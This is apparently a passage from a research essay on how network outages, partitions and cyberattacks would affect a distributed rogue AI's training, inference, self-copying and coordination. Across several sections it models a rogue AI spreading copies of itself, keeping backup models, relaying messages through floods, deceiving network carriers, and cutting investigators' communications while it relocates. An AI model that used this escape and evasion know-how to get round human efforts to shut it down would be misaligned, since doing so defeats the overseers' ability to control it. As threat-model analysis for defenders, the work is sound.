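Google's newer method avoids this by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and never making it wait. A central synchroniser collects pieces of the weights from whichever groups respond, averages them, and sends the result back. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested it with simulated failures. The team assumed that each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, something then fails every 26 seconds:

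365 × 24 × 3,600 / 1,200,000 = 26

Under these conditions, ordinary training did useful work 27 percent of the time. A version that could continue on only the healthy chips reached 58 percent, and the new method with eight groups reached 88 percent. The finished models scored about the same on tests. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips and imposed the failures of a much larger system on them.

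In this design, a group that lost its connection would go on training alone. When contact returned, the updates it had missed would overwrite its version piece by piece, and after a long absence it would copy the current state from another group. If a partition split eight groups in half, only the half with the synchroniser would keep a common model. The other four groups' models would diverge until somebody gave those groups their own synchroniser.

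A model divided into stages has a different weakness, because neither half can do anything if it lacks a stage. Suppose there are seven stages with three machines each, and each machine is equally likely to end up on either side. The chance that one side has all seven stages is

(1 − (1/2)³)⁷ = (7/8)⁷ = 39 percent

With ten machines per stage, it is 99 percent. A real partition would follow geography, though, so it might cut off all ten machines if they were in one country. In smaller tests by Avraham and colleagues, training suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines joined the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

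All of these systems also have central parts that an attacker could go after:

- INTELLECT-1 kept its list of active nodes in one store.
- Covenant's contributors exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and a validator chose which updates to use.
- In Agora, a single program admits new machines.
- Google's method depends on the synchroniser, which runs on separate and more reliable hardware.

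Losing Agora's program would probably only keep newcomers out, while losing Covenant's storage would have stopped the exchange of updates. Some of these parts exist because the contributors are strangers who might cheat, so copies of one AI that trusted each other might not need those parts.

Researchers are also trying to train models without exact agreement between the copies. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the usual synchronisation as brittle when machines are slow or briefly unavailable. It replaces part of that synchronisation with "gossip", in which the machines mix their weights only approximately. A missed exchange then makes the copies slightly less alike but doesn't stop the run. The experiments used models of up to about a billion parameters.

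The accounts of these runs describe faults, slow links and volunteers who left, but no deliberate attacks on the network. An attacker could pick the worst moment and make many nodes fail at once. A failure of that kind forced INTELLECT-1 to go back to a saved version.

### Answering requests

A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bytes, or 3 kilobits, per second. Even a poor connection can carry many such streams. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, sends more data because it often includes a long history with each request. If it makes 200 requests of 20,000 tokens each, it sends 16 megabytes in total, which takes about six seconds at 20 Mbps.

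Delay doesn't matter much here either. After the cable breaks off Perth, a round trip to Singapore by way of Japan would have taken at least 160 milliseconds. Over 200 requests, that adds up to at least 32 seconds in a task that might take half an hour. A voice conversation or a robot would be more sensitive to delay.

The connection has to work whenever the agent needs an answer from the model. DNS resolvers can keep working during an outage by using stored answers, because people ask for the same names repeatedly. Most requests to a model are new, so stored answers help little. A two-hour outage stops the agent for two hours unless it can use another model.

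Delay becomes a serious problem if the model is divided between sites. The model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and each token has to pass through every stage. With seven stages and 50 milliseconds for each hop, a token takes at least 0.35 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about six minutes. More bandwidth would help little. In a model like Covenant-72B, each stage sends the next 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which takes only seven milliseconds at 20 Mbps. Such a system could still do a lot of work by handling many requests at once, but each would be slow.

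### Copying and coordinating

Copying a model requires bandwidth but not an unbroken connection. A transfer can resume where it stopped, so an hour-long outage usually delays it by about an hour. Someone could also carry 500 GB on a pocket-sized drive, which no attack on routing or DNS can prevent.

A slow network could slow the spread of an AI that was trying to copy itself. Suppose each copy of a 500 GB model sends itself to one new machine at a time. At 1 Gbps, the number of copies doubles every 67 minutes, so one copy becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, or about 11 hours. At 20 Mbps, the same growth takes 23 days. Reducing bandwidth, even without cutting every link, could therefore give people much more time to respond.

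But the calculation assumes that suitable machines are already available. Running the model at a useful speed takes enough fast memory to hold all the weights, which means at least seven GPUs with 80 GB each, and few computers have that. If finding such machines and gaining access to them takes days, the speed of the link hardly matters. A smaller model would fit on many more machines and take less time to transfer.

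Coordination needs the least bandwidth. If 1,000 copies each send a report of 1,000 tokens to all the others every hour, each copy receives 4 megabytes an hour, or about 9 kilobits per second. A satellite link far too small to replace a cable could easily carry this. The copies could keep a list of each other's addresses in case DNS failed, as Vermeer expects. Reports can also wait at an intermediate machine until the recipient is back online. Urgent messages are harder, because a warning that investigators have arrived at one site is useless to the others if it comes the next day.

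### When copies have to agree

Small messages can still be essential. In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a limit that Eric Brewer had proposed two years earlier, now usually called the CAP theorem. It concerns three properties of a system that keeps shared data on several machines:

- Consistency means that every reader gets the latest value, as if there were only one copy of the data.
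- Availability means that every working machine that receives a request eventually answers it.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its promises even when messages between machines are lost.

The theorem is that no system can guarantee all three. To see the core of the proof, suppose two machines both store the number 1, and the link between them fails. Someone changes the number to 2 on the first machine, and someone else then requests it from the second. If the second machine returns 1, the system isn't consistent. If it waits for an update from the first machine, it may wait forever, so the system isn't available.

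The same thing would happen to two copies of an AI that shared an account with $1,000 in it. If the link between them failed and each committed to spending $800, together they would have committed $600 more than the account held. To prevent this, at least one copy would have to stop spending while the link was down. The copies could instead split the money in advance, with $500 each, but then neither could make an $800 purchase.

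One common solution is to require a majority for joint decisions. If 100 copies split into groups of 60 and 40, the 60 can still make these decisions, and the 40 can detect that they are a minority. If they split into groups of 40, 35 and 25, no group has the necessary 51. Dividing a network into several pieces therefore does more damage to this kind of agreement than cutting off one small part. Without the rule, each group could decide for itself, but the groups might work against each other. They also couldn't tell whether the missing copies had been switched off or were out of reach.

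Some tasks need less agreement than this. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team applies Brewer's idea to training and argues that ordinary training prioritizes consistency too much. Its method lets the groups keep training with slightly different weights, because averaging removes most of the difference later. Copies with the same goals could similarly agree on rules before losing contact, such as which copy does which task. Those rules would work until something happened that they didn't cover.

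### Three designs under a partition

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across their own distant data centres from communities that pool machines over the internet without central control. A third arrangement is common for finished models, with programs in many places sending requests to a model hosted elsewhere. A network partition would affect each arrangement differently.

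A model in a few large data centres keeps all its computing power when the links between them are cut. Each site has the weights and thousands of chips, so it can keep working for anyone who can still reach it. The sites can no longer train the model together, and each loses contact with users on the other side of the cut. Shared planning suffers little if only two or three sites have to agree, although two sites cut off from each other still can't form a majority. The model can hardly spread to new sites, because few other buildings could hold it.

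Disrupting the public internet might not separate the data centres, because large companies link their sites with private fibre, as Facebook did with its backbone. An attacker would have to cut that fibre or get the owner to disconnect it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity. Sites that large are impossible to hide, and switching off their power may be simpler than attacking their connections.

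An AI system made up of many self-sufficient copies loses very little computing power when connections fail. Each copy has its own weights and hardware, so it can go on reasoning with no connection at all, but it can act only on systems it can still contact. Shared plans go out of date, and copies that need to agree with each other may have to stop. The copies can keep spreading to machines in their own part of the network, but not beyond it. When the connections return, all the copies are still there, though they may have different plans.

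Agents that call a remote model depend on the connection most. Once it fails, they can't reason and can only follow simple instructions. The model keeps its computing power but loses access to the systems the agents were operating for it. New agents can't start work on the side of the partition cut off from the model. A flood of traffic or a false route aimed at the model's address could stop all the agents at once if they had no other address to try.

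An agent could keep working when cut off from the network by storing a smaller model on its own machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which AI-driven programs ran on local models without any central service. The smaller model would probably be less capable, so the agent would still be weakened while cut off. An AI that expected people to attack its connections would have good reason to prepare such a backup, or to spread complete copies of itself beforehand.

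### Effects of each kind of disruption

In this table, "measured" means someone has recorded the effect on AI training or on ordinary web services. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how much data each activity needs and how long the activity can wait.

| Disruption | Training across sites | Answering requests | Copying the model | Coordinating copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or slower routes, as after a cable break | Measured for distance, not damage: synchronising took 469 seconds worldwide and 103 within the US | Inferred: slightly slower answers | Inferred: slower in proportion to the lost bandwidth | Inferred: almost no effect |
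| Some machines drop out | Measured: newer systems carry on; INTELLECT-1 went back to a saved version after losing 4 of 12 nodes | Inferred: other sites take over if they have room | Inferred: resumes from another copy | Inferred: the others continue if they still have a majority or don't need one |
| DNS fails | Inferred: little effect between machines with stored addresses | Measured on web services: users lose access as stored answers expire | Inferred: little effect if the address is known | Inferred: little effect if the addresses are known |
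| A hijack or flood hits one site for hours | Inferred: the site drops out and rejoins later | Measured on web services: YouTube and many of Dyn's customers became unreachable | Inferred: pauses, then resumes | Inferred: messages wait or take another path |
| A country shuts off its international links for weeks | Inferred: training across the border stops | Measured on web services: most foreign services become unreachable | Inferred: stops at the border but continues inside if the domestic network works | Inferred: some messages may still get through |

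The last entry is the most uncertain. Bitcoin transactions continued through Iran's blackout, but they may have come from people the government chose to leave connected. An AI without that access would have to find a satellite link or a gap in the filtering, and use it without the authorities noticing.

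## What the cases show about whether disruption is easier than taking control

People who could break into a distributed AI's machines would have less need to cause an outage, because they could switch the machines off directly. Operations against a satellite network, a telephone company and a uranium enrichment plant give some idea of how hard it is to break in, and what an intruder can do that can't be done by flooding a network with traffic or announcing a false route.

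### Viasat and Kyivstar

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders cut off thousands of users of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They got in through a misconfigured virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access to internal systems. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* describes how they then reached the part of the network that manages customers' equipment and sent commands that stopped modems from connecting.

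Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, all in one section of the consumer service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and reports a loss of military communications at the start of the war, so a fairly small outage may have come at a very bad time. According to TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers*, the network stayed offline for several days. DEF CON's talk summary *Defending KA-SAT* reports that further attacks on users' connections continued for many weeks, so the intrusion apparently hadn't given the attackers lasting control of the network.

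On 12 December 2023, intruders shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million users. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Russian Hackers Breached Telecom Giant Months Ahead of Cyberattack* (2024) dates full restoration to 20 December. Illia Vitiuk, who headed cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers first tried to get in by March 2023, succeeded by May and probably had full access from November, according to The Record's summary. Kyivstar's chief executive said the hackers had used an employee's compromised account, according to EMEA Tribune's *SBU cybersecurity chief hackers had access to Kyivstar months before December attack*.

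Vitiuk said the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar denied losing any, but the eight-day recovery fits Vitiuk's account better. He also said Kyivstar was a wealthy company that had invested a lot in security (Insurance Journal, 2024).

Rogers, which had about half as many customers as Kyivstar, took 26 hours to recover from its own mistake in 2022. Its equipment was intact, and its engineers mainly had to find the cause. If Vitiuk is right, Kyivstar's engineers had to rebuild systems that attackers had destroyed. The most similar outside attack on a telephone company, the Mirai floods against Lonestar Cell, may not have taken Liberia offline.

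### Stuxnet and the price of a precise effect

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Its makers wanted to manipulate equipment secretly, which is much harder than causing an outage. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because engineers' knowledge of how to run the centrifuges mostly wasn't stored on computers, where hackers could have copied it.

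Slayton uses the case to challenge the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She compares what each side stands to gain after costs:

(attacker's benefit − attacker's cost) compared with (defender's benefit − defender's cost)

The result depends on the operation. Breaking into an office network is cheap, but making a machine fail in a particular way requires knowledge of the machine, and costs rise as the goal becomes more complex. The value of the target also matters. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme so highly that Stuxnet could seem worthwhile to its sponsors despite the poor return.

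By this reasoning, an attacker who only wants a service to stop has an easy goal, because many different failures would achieve it. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* distinguishes disruption from degradation, which makes a system itself work worse, and argues that the skills needed for degradation favour the defender.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article, explains why operations that depend on hacking so often disappoint their sponsors. Hackers have to find a flaw in a system that somebody else designed, exploit it unnoticed, gain control, and keep that control until they have done the damage. Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between three things:

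- speed, the time from the start of the operation to its effect
- intensity, how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control, over both the target system and the consequences

Hackers who hurry make more mistakes, those who enter more machines are more likely to be noticed, and those who proceed carefully need more time. Stuxnet, for example, took about five years to develop. Maschmeyer tests these trade-offs on five operations against Ukraine. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that Vitiuk also blamed for the attack on Kyivstar.

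| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity for up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Substation near Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Partial blackout for 75 minutes | Malware sent some commands to the wrong addresses |
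| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Malware spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | Tighter control kept the damage small |

Only NotPetya had an economic effect large enough to measure, about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's annual output, and its makers had lost control of it. The later attack on Kyivstar was more successful. The intruders severely damaged the one company they had chosen, but it took them at least nine months of work. That fits the trade-off, although Maschmeyer expected victims to discover most operations this slow before they had any effect.

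A footnote in his article exempts denial-of-service attacks, which he considers of little importance in conflicts between states. The trade-off doesn't apply to them because they don't rely on secret access. In a later exchange, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) observes that a weapon remains deadly even if the victim knows it is coming, while a hacker who is discovered can lose everything. An anchor can cut a cable even if the victim expects it, and a flood of traffic can still disrupt a service if it exceeds the defender's capacity. A false route doesn't need secrecy either, but it works only until other networks stop accepting it.

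Healey (2022) took the other side of that exchange in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*. He thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach thousands of victims through software they all use. He also repeats his 2013 observation that the effects of cyber incidents had been "either widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". This describes disruption from outside quite well. YouTube was unreachable from much of the world for about two hours, while a cable break can isolate one group of islands for weeks.

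### The cases compared

This table groups the main cases by cause. The false route to YouTube belongs under both order and mistake, though from YouTube's point of view an outsider caused it.

| Cause | Case | Access needed | Skill and cost | Reach | Duration | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Flood against Dyn, 2016 | None at Dyn | Low: public code and up to 100,000 infected devices | Many well-known websites | Several hours, in two waves | Dyn |
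| Outsider | Hijack of Softaculous, 2026 | BGP connection to a provider with poor filtering | Moderate | One company; at the peak, 72% of sampled networks | 33 hours, with a long break | Its hosting company or the hijacker's provider |
| Outsider or accident | Anchor on a cable | A ship above the cable | Low | Anything from no noticeable effect to a whole island group | Usually weeks | A specialised ship |
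| Order and mistake | False route to YouTube, 2008 | BGP connection to a provider with poor filtering | Very low: one announcement | Most of the internet's access to YouTube | 2 hours 14 minutes | YouTube in part, PCCW Global fully |
| Order | Egypt, 2011 | Authority over internet providers | No technical skill | Nearly the whole country | 5½ days | The government |
| Order | Iran, February to May 2026 | Control of the national gateway | Years of centralising the network | Nearly all international traffic | 86 to 88 days | The government |
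| Mistake | Facebook, 2021 | Control of the backbone | One command | All of its main services, worldwide | About 6 hours | Facebook, partly on site |
| Mistake | Rogers, 2022 | Control of the core routers | One deleted filter | Over 12 million customers | About 26 hours | Rogers |
| Intrusion | Viasat, 2022 | Entry to the management network | High: probably a state agency | Tens of thousands of customers | Several days | Viasat |
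| Intrusion | Kyivstar, 2023 | Full access to the core | High: at least 7 months inside | About 24 million users | 8 days | Kyivstar |
| Intrusion, no outage | Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Entry to the plant's control systems | Very high: about five years | One plant | Under 3 months' delay | Iran's engineers |

How long an outage lasted depended less on how it started than on the people who could end it. Iran's shutdown lasted almost three months because the government that could reverse it had ordered it. Cable repairs take weeks because a ship has to sail to the break. Facebook's worldwide outage ended the same day because its engineers wanted to fix it and had working equipment.

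Famous cases don't show how often attacks succeed. A company that stops an intruder may never disclose it, and millions of traffic floods get no publicity because they fail or because the victim is small.

### Why disruption should be easier

An attacker can silence a service from outside without finding a secret flaw in it. Dyn's attackers used software that was already public, and the false route to YouTube was an ordinary routing announcement. Strong passwords and well-written programs at the target wouldn't have stopped either disruption. An intruder may lose months of work when the victim repairs a flaw, but the owner of a botnet can usually try again the next day with the same devices. Defenders can learn from repeated attacks, though, and Dyn had learned enough by the third wave to stop it.

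The attacker can also pick the weakest of the shared parts that a service relies on. Physical limits help the attacker too. A 10 Gbps link carries no more than 10 Gbps, however good the software at either end is, and no program can repair a cut fibre. These limits matter most against an opponent with excellent software, such as a very capable AI.

### Why control achieves more

Outsiders have rarely kept an important service offline for long. Their floods and false routes mostly lasted minutes or hours, and the longer attacks mainly hit small victims, such as websites that floods kept offline for weeks. Cable damage lasts longer but usually has little effect where there are many cables. People who already had authority over the network caused the largest outages, either by order or by mistake. An intruder who reaches the same controls can do comparable damage, as the one at Kyivstar did.

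Disruption also doesn't give the attacker lasting control of the victim's machines, which may be why the Softaculous hijackers used their false route to break in. And disruption sometimes depends on breaking in elsewhere, since a botnet flood is easy to launch only because thousands of other people's devices are poorly secured and can be taken over.

On this evidence, disruption is clearly easier than taking control if the aim is to make a poorly protected service unreachable for an afternoon, but not clearly easier if the aim is to stop a large network for a week. Apart from shutdowns by governments on their own territory, the best example of the longer disruption is the attack on Kyivstar, which required an intrusion.

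### Breaking in has become faster

Maschmeyer's examples come from a time when people had to search for flaws themselves, which often took months. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents exploited third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic, which invites outsiders to test its security, confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they hadn't reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

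The 12-hour figure may oversimplify what happened. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day.

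The agents didn't reach the weights, but that doesn't prove they couldn't have. Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, had reviewed Cathedral's draft. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thought the researchers had found a serious problem that many companies share when they connect outside software to their systems, and that Anthropic could have handled it better.

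In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Warner attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. Without details of the test, it is hard to know how much access the model had at the start, or whether it took control of anything important. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and many of them regularly used other models for security work.

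Breaking into a company is therefore much easier than it was when Maschmeyer wrote, at least at the edges of its network. The steps after entry may still be slow. Kyivstar's intruders apparently needed about six months to get from their first foothold to full access, and no public account shows AI agents doing the same in hours against a comparable company. If agents become able to do so, human attackers with good AI tools will have less reason to settle for disruption.

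### When a more capable AI defends the network

Human attackers would face a different problem if the defender were an AI far better at computer security than they were. It could find and repair flaws in its own software before anyone else found them, and watch every machine at once. Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers map networks and defenders detect intrusions, leaving the trade-off in place. Healey is less confident about defence, because new technology has often favoured attackers and only the best-equipped "security one percent" could afford AI-driven protection. But a highly capable rogue AI would presumably belong to that one percent. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments from the literature for an attacker advantage and nine for a defender advantage, so researchers hadn't settled the matter even for ordinary conflicts.

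Such an AI could respond to some kinds of disruption much faster than people do:

- Detection. Hetzner took about 12 hours to respond to the Softaculous hijack. An AI that monitored routing data could have noticed it almost at once.
- Filtering. An AI might distinguish attack packets from real ones more accurately and adapt as the flood changed. Large defenders already do much of this automatically, so the gain could be modest.
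- Rerouting. Two copies that couldn't reach each other directly could relay messages through a third, even if the routers between them had no working path.

A distributed AI would still face physical limits. A copy behind a cut fibre would need another link, and thinking faster wouldn't get a repair ship to Perth any sooner. A filter behind a full link could act only on the packets that had got through.

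Good software could, however, reduce how much the AI needs from a damaged link. Suppose a flood of 10 Tbps hits a site with a 10 Gbps connection, and the router drops packets at random. One packet in 1,000 gets through. A copy that needs 9 kilobits per second to coordinate with 999 others could still receive that much if the others sent a total of

9 kbps × 1,000 = 9 Mbps

with enough repetition to make up for the losses. This assumes that no link further upstream fills up and that nobody filters out the messages. A flood that would ruin a website might therefore leave the copies able to plan together. Cutting every cable to the site, and blocking any radio or satellite link, would stop them.

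The AI's skill also matters less if somebody else controls the equipment. Softaculous used addresses that belonged to Hetzner, so it couldn't announce a competing route itself. A rogue AI on rented or stolen machines would be in the same position. The companies that run the surrounding routers could drop its traffic without getting past its defences, and the building's owner could unplug the cable.

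Unlike ordinary attackers, people fighting a rogue AI could thus use orders as well as floods and false routes. Orders caused some of the longest outages in the table. But authority over networks is spread across thousands of companies in many countries, and it is useful only while those companies control their own routers. They might lose that control to an AI capable of keeping experts out of its own machines.

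Deception could be enough in some cases. A hijacker in 2025 used forged documents to persuade a carrier to provide a BGP connection, and an AI might imitate a customer, an engineer or a government official just as convincingly. If it took over the routers, people would have to go to the sites and disconnect the routers by hand. This is easier than repairing them, as Facebook's engineers had to, because unplugging a cable doesn't require logging in.

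### An AI could attack the network too

An AI could attack people's connections in almost all the ways they could attack its own. It could assemble a botnet or send false routes through a compromised network. It could also carry out an attack like the one on Kyivstar, which would be worse because engineers might lose the systems they needed for the repair. Cutting cables would be harder for an AI without robots or human helpers, so physical methods favour people for now.

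Maschmeyer asked Healey how a state could "burn down" the internet to hurt a rival without hurting itself as much. The question applies equally to attacks on a distributed AI. People use the internet to make payments, run hospitals, place emergency calls and defend the network itself. An AI made up of self-sufficient copies might lose less than the public in a long, worldwide outage.

The AI would still depend on people. Its machines would need electricity, cooling and eventually spare parts, which human industries supply using the same network. An outage bad enough to stop power plants would stop the AI's data centres too. Unless it had its own supplies, it would have a reason to keep at least part of the network running.

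Timing could decide which side gains more from an outage. The attack on Viasat coincided with an invasion, so Russian troops could exploit the confusion while it lasted. People could cut off a data centre just before they entered it, so that the AI couldn't warn its other copies or send them new data. If they weren't ready to enter, the outage would only give both sides time to prepare. An AI might use the same tactic by cutting communications between investigators while it moved to new machines.

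How much people have to disconnect also matters. Isolating one known data centre does the public little harm and deprives the AI of everything that site contributes. If nobody knows where the AI is running, people have to disconnect much more to be sure of affecting it, and most of what they disconnect will be their own systems.
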